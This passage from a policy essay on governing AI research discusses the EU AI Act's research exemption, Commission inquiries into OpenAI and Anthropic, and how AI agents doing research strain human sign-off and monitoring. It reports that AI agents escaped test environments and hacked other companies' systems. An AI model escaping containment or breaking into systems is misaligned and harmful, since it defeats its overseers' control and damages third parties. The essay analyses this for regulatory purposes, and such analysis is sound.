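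The European Commission has stronger powers than any invited evaluator, if they apply. The Next Web reported that by mid-October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month.

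Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act doesn't cover such testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market or into service. On this reading, a company could run a dangerous experiment for months without breaking the Act, as long as it hadn't released the model.

Another part of the Act supports the opposite view. It requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. That duty would mean little if development were always exempt. The lawyers could reply that the duty begins only when a company brings a model to market, and that the company must then look back at how it developed the model. In that case, the duty might not apply to a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI never released.

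The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. An agent that accidentally escapes and breaks into another company's computers is acting in the real world, but its escape hardly fits that definition. Oddly, the Act would then cover a careful public trial but not an escape.

Staff use may be the most important borderline case. Under the Act, a company can put an AI system into service by using it itself within the EU, so the Act might cover a system that employees use for their daily work in Dublin but not the same system used in San Francisco. The lawyers seem to have the better case on models that never left the test environment, while the Commission seems to have the better case on models that staff were already using in Europe or that customers could already buy.

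The dispute shows a weakness of regulating products instead of research. Biosafety inspections, by contrast, cover research on viruses before there is any product to sell. If the Commission loses, European legislators could fix the problem by applying some duties as soon as a company starts to train a sufficiently capable model, although they would still need a way to enforce those duties abroad.

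### When AI agents are the researchers

Every kind of governance described so far assumes that people do the research. That assumption is becoming less true. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI estimated how often its AI agents complete research tasks unaided. In October, the agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

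These figures cover tasks that staff chose to hand over, so they don't mean that AI does nearly half of OpenAI's research. People still choose most of the questions. But the work is already expensive. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days. Very few university laboratories could pay that for each scientist, so research by agents may further concentrate research capacity in the companies that make them.

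Many existing rules depend on training, vetting and punishing named people. An AI agent has no criminal record to check or career to lose. The American pathogen policy also doesn't cover most purely computational research, so an agent could design a dangerous organism before its ban applied to anyone.

When companies and AI systems do the research, rules about the experiment or the institution should hold up better than rules about individual scientists. An airtight cabinet works the same way whoever planned the study. Farquhar and colleagues proposed liability without proof of negligence. This would be especially useful when an AI agent made the decision, because it may be impossible to say which person was careless, but it still couldn't cover a global catastrophe.

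A regulator could also insist that a named person take responsibility for everything an agent does. This is a good rule while there are few enough tasks for that person to check. If a researcher's agents finish 50 tasks a day and she spends six minutes checking each, she needs five hours. If they finish 500, she needs 50 hours, and her signature is little evidence that she checked the work. She could ask other agents to do the checking, but copies of the same model are likely to share the same blind spots, so a pair of them gives less protection than two people in a community biology laboratory.

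The number of tasks also changes the risk. Suppose an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of doing something seriously harmful in any one task. A company that gives it a million tasks a month then has about a 63% chance of at least one such event in any given month. A human researcher with the same failure rate could work for a lifetime without causing one.

Research culture might be easier to change. Universities have to teach each new scientist separately, and some won't listen. A company that found a reliable way to make one AI agent cautious could give the same habit to every copy at once. It could also give every copy a bad habit by mistake, or remove the caution because it slowed the work down. The company's managers would have far more control over the culture than any laboratory head has today.

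Outsiders may also lose their best source of information about secret projects, which is the people who work on them. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, employed tens of thousands of people, and a few of them defected and told outsiders about it. A secret project run mostly by AI agents might need only a handful of people. Fewer people could then refuse, resign or talk to a journalist, and those few would probably be the ones who most wanted the project to succeed.
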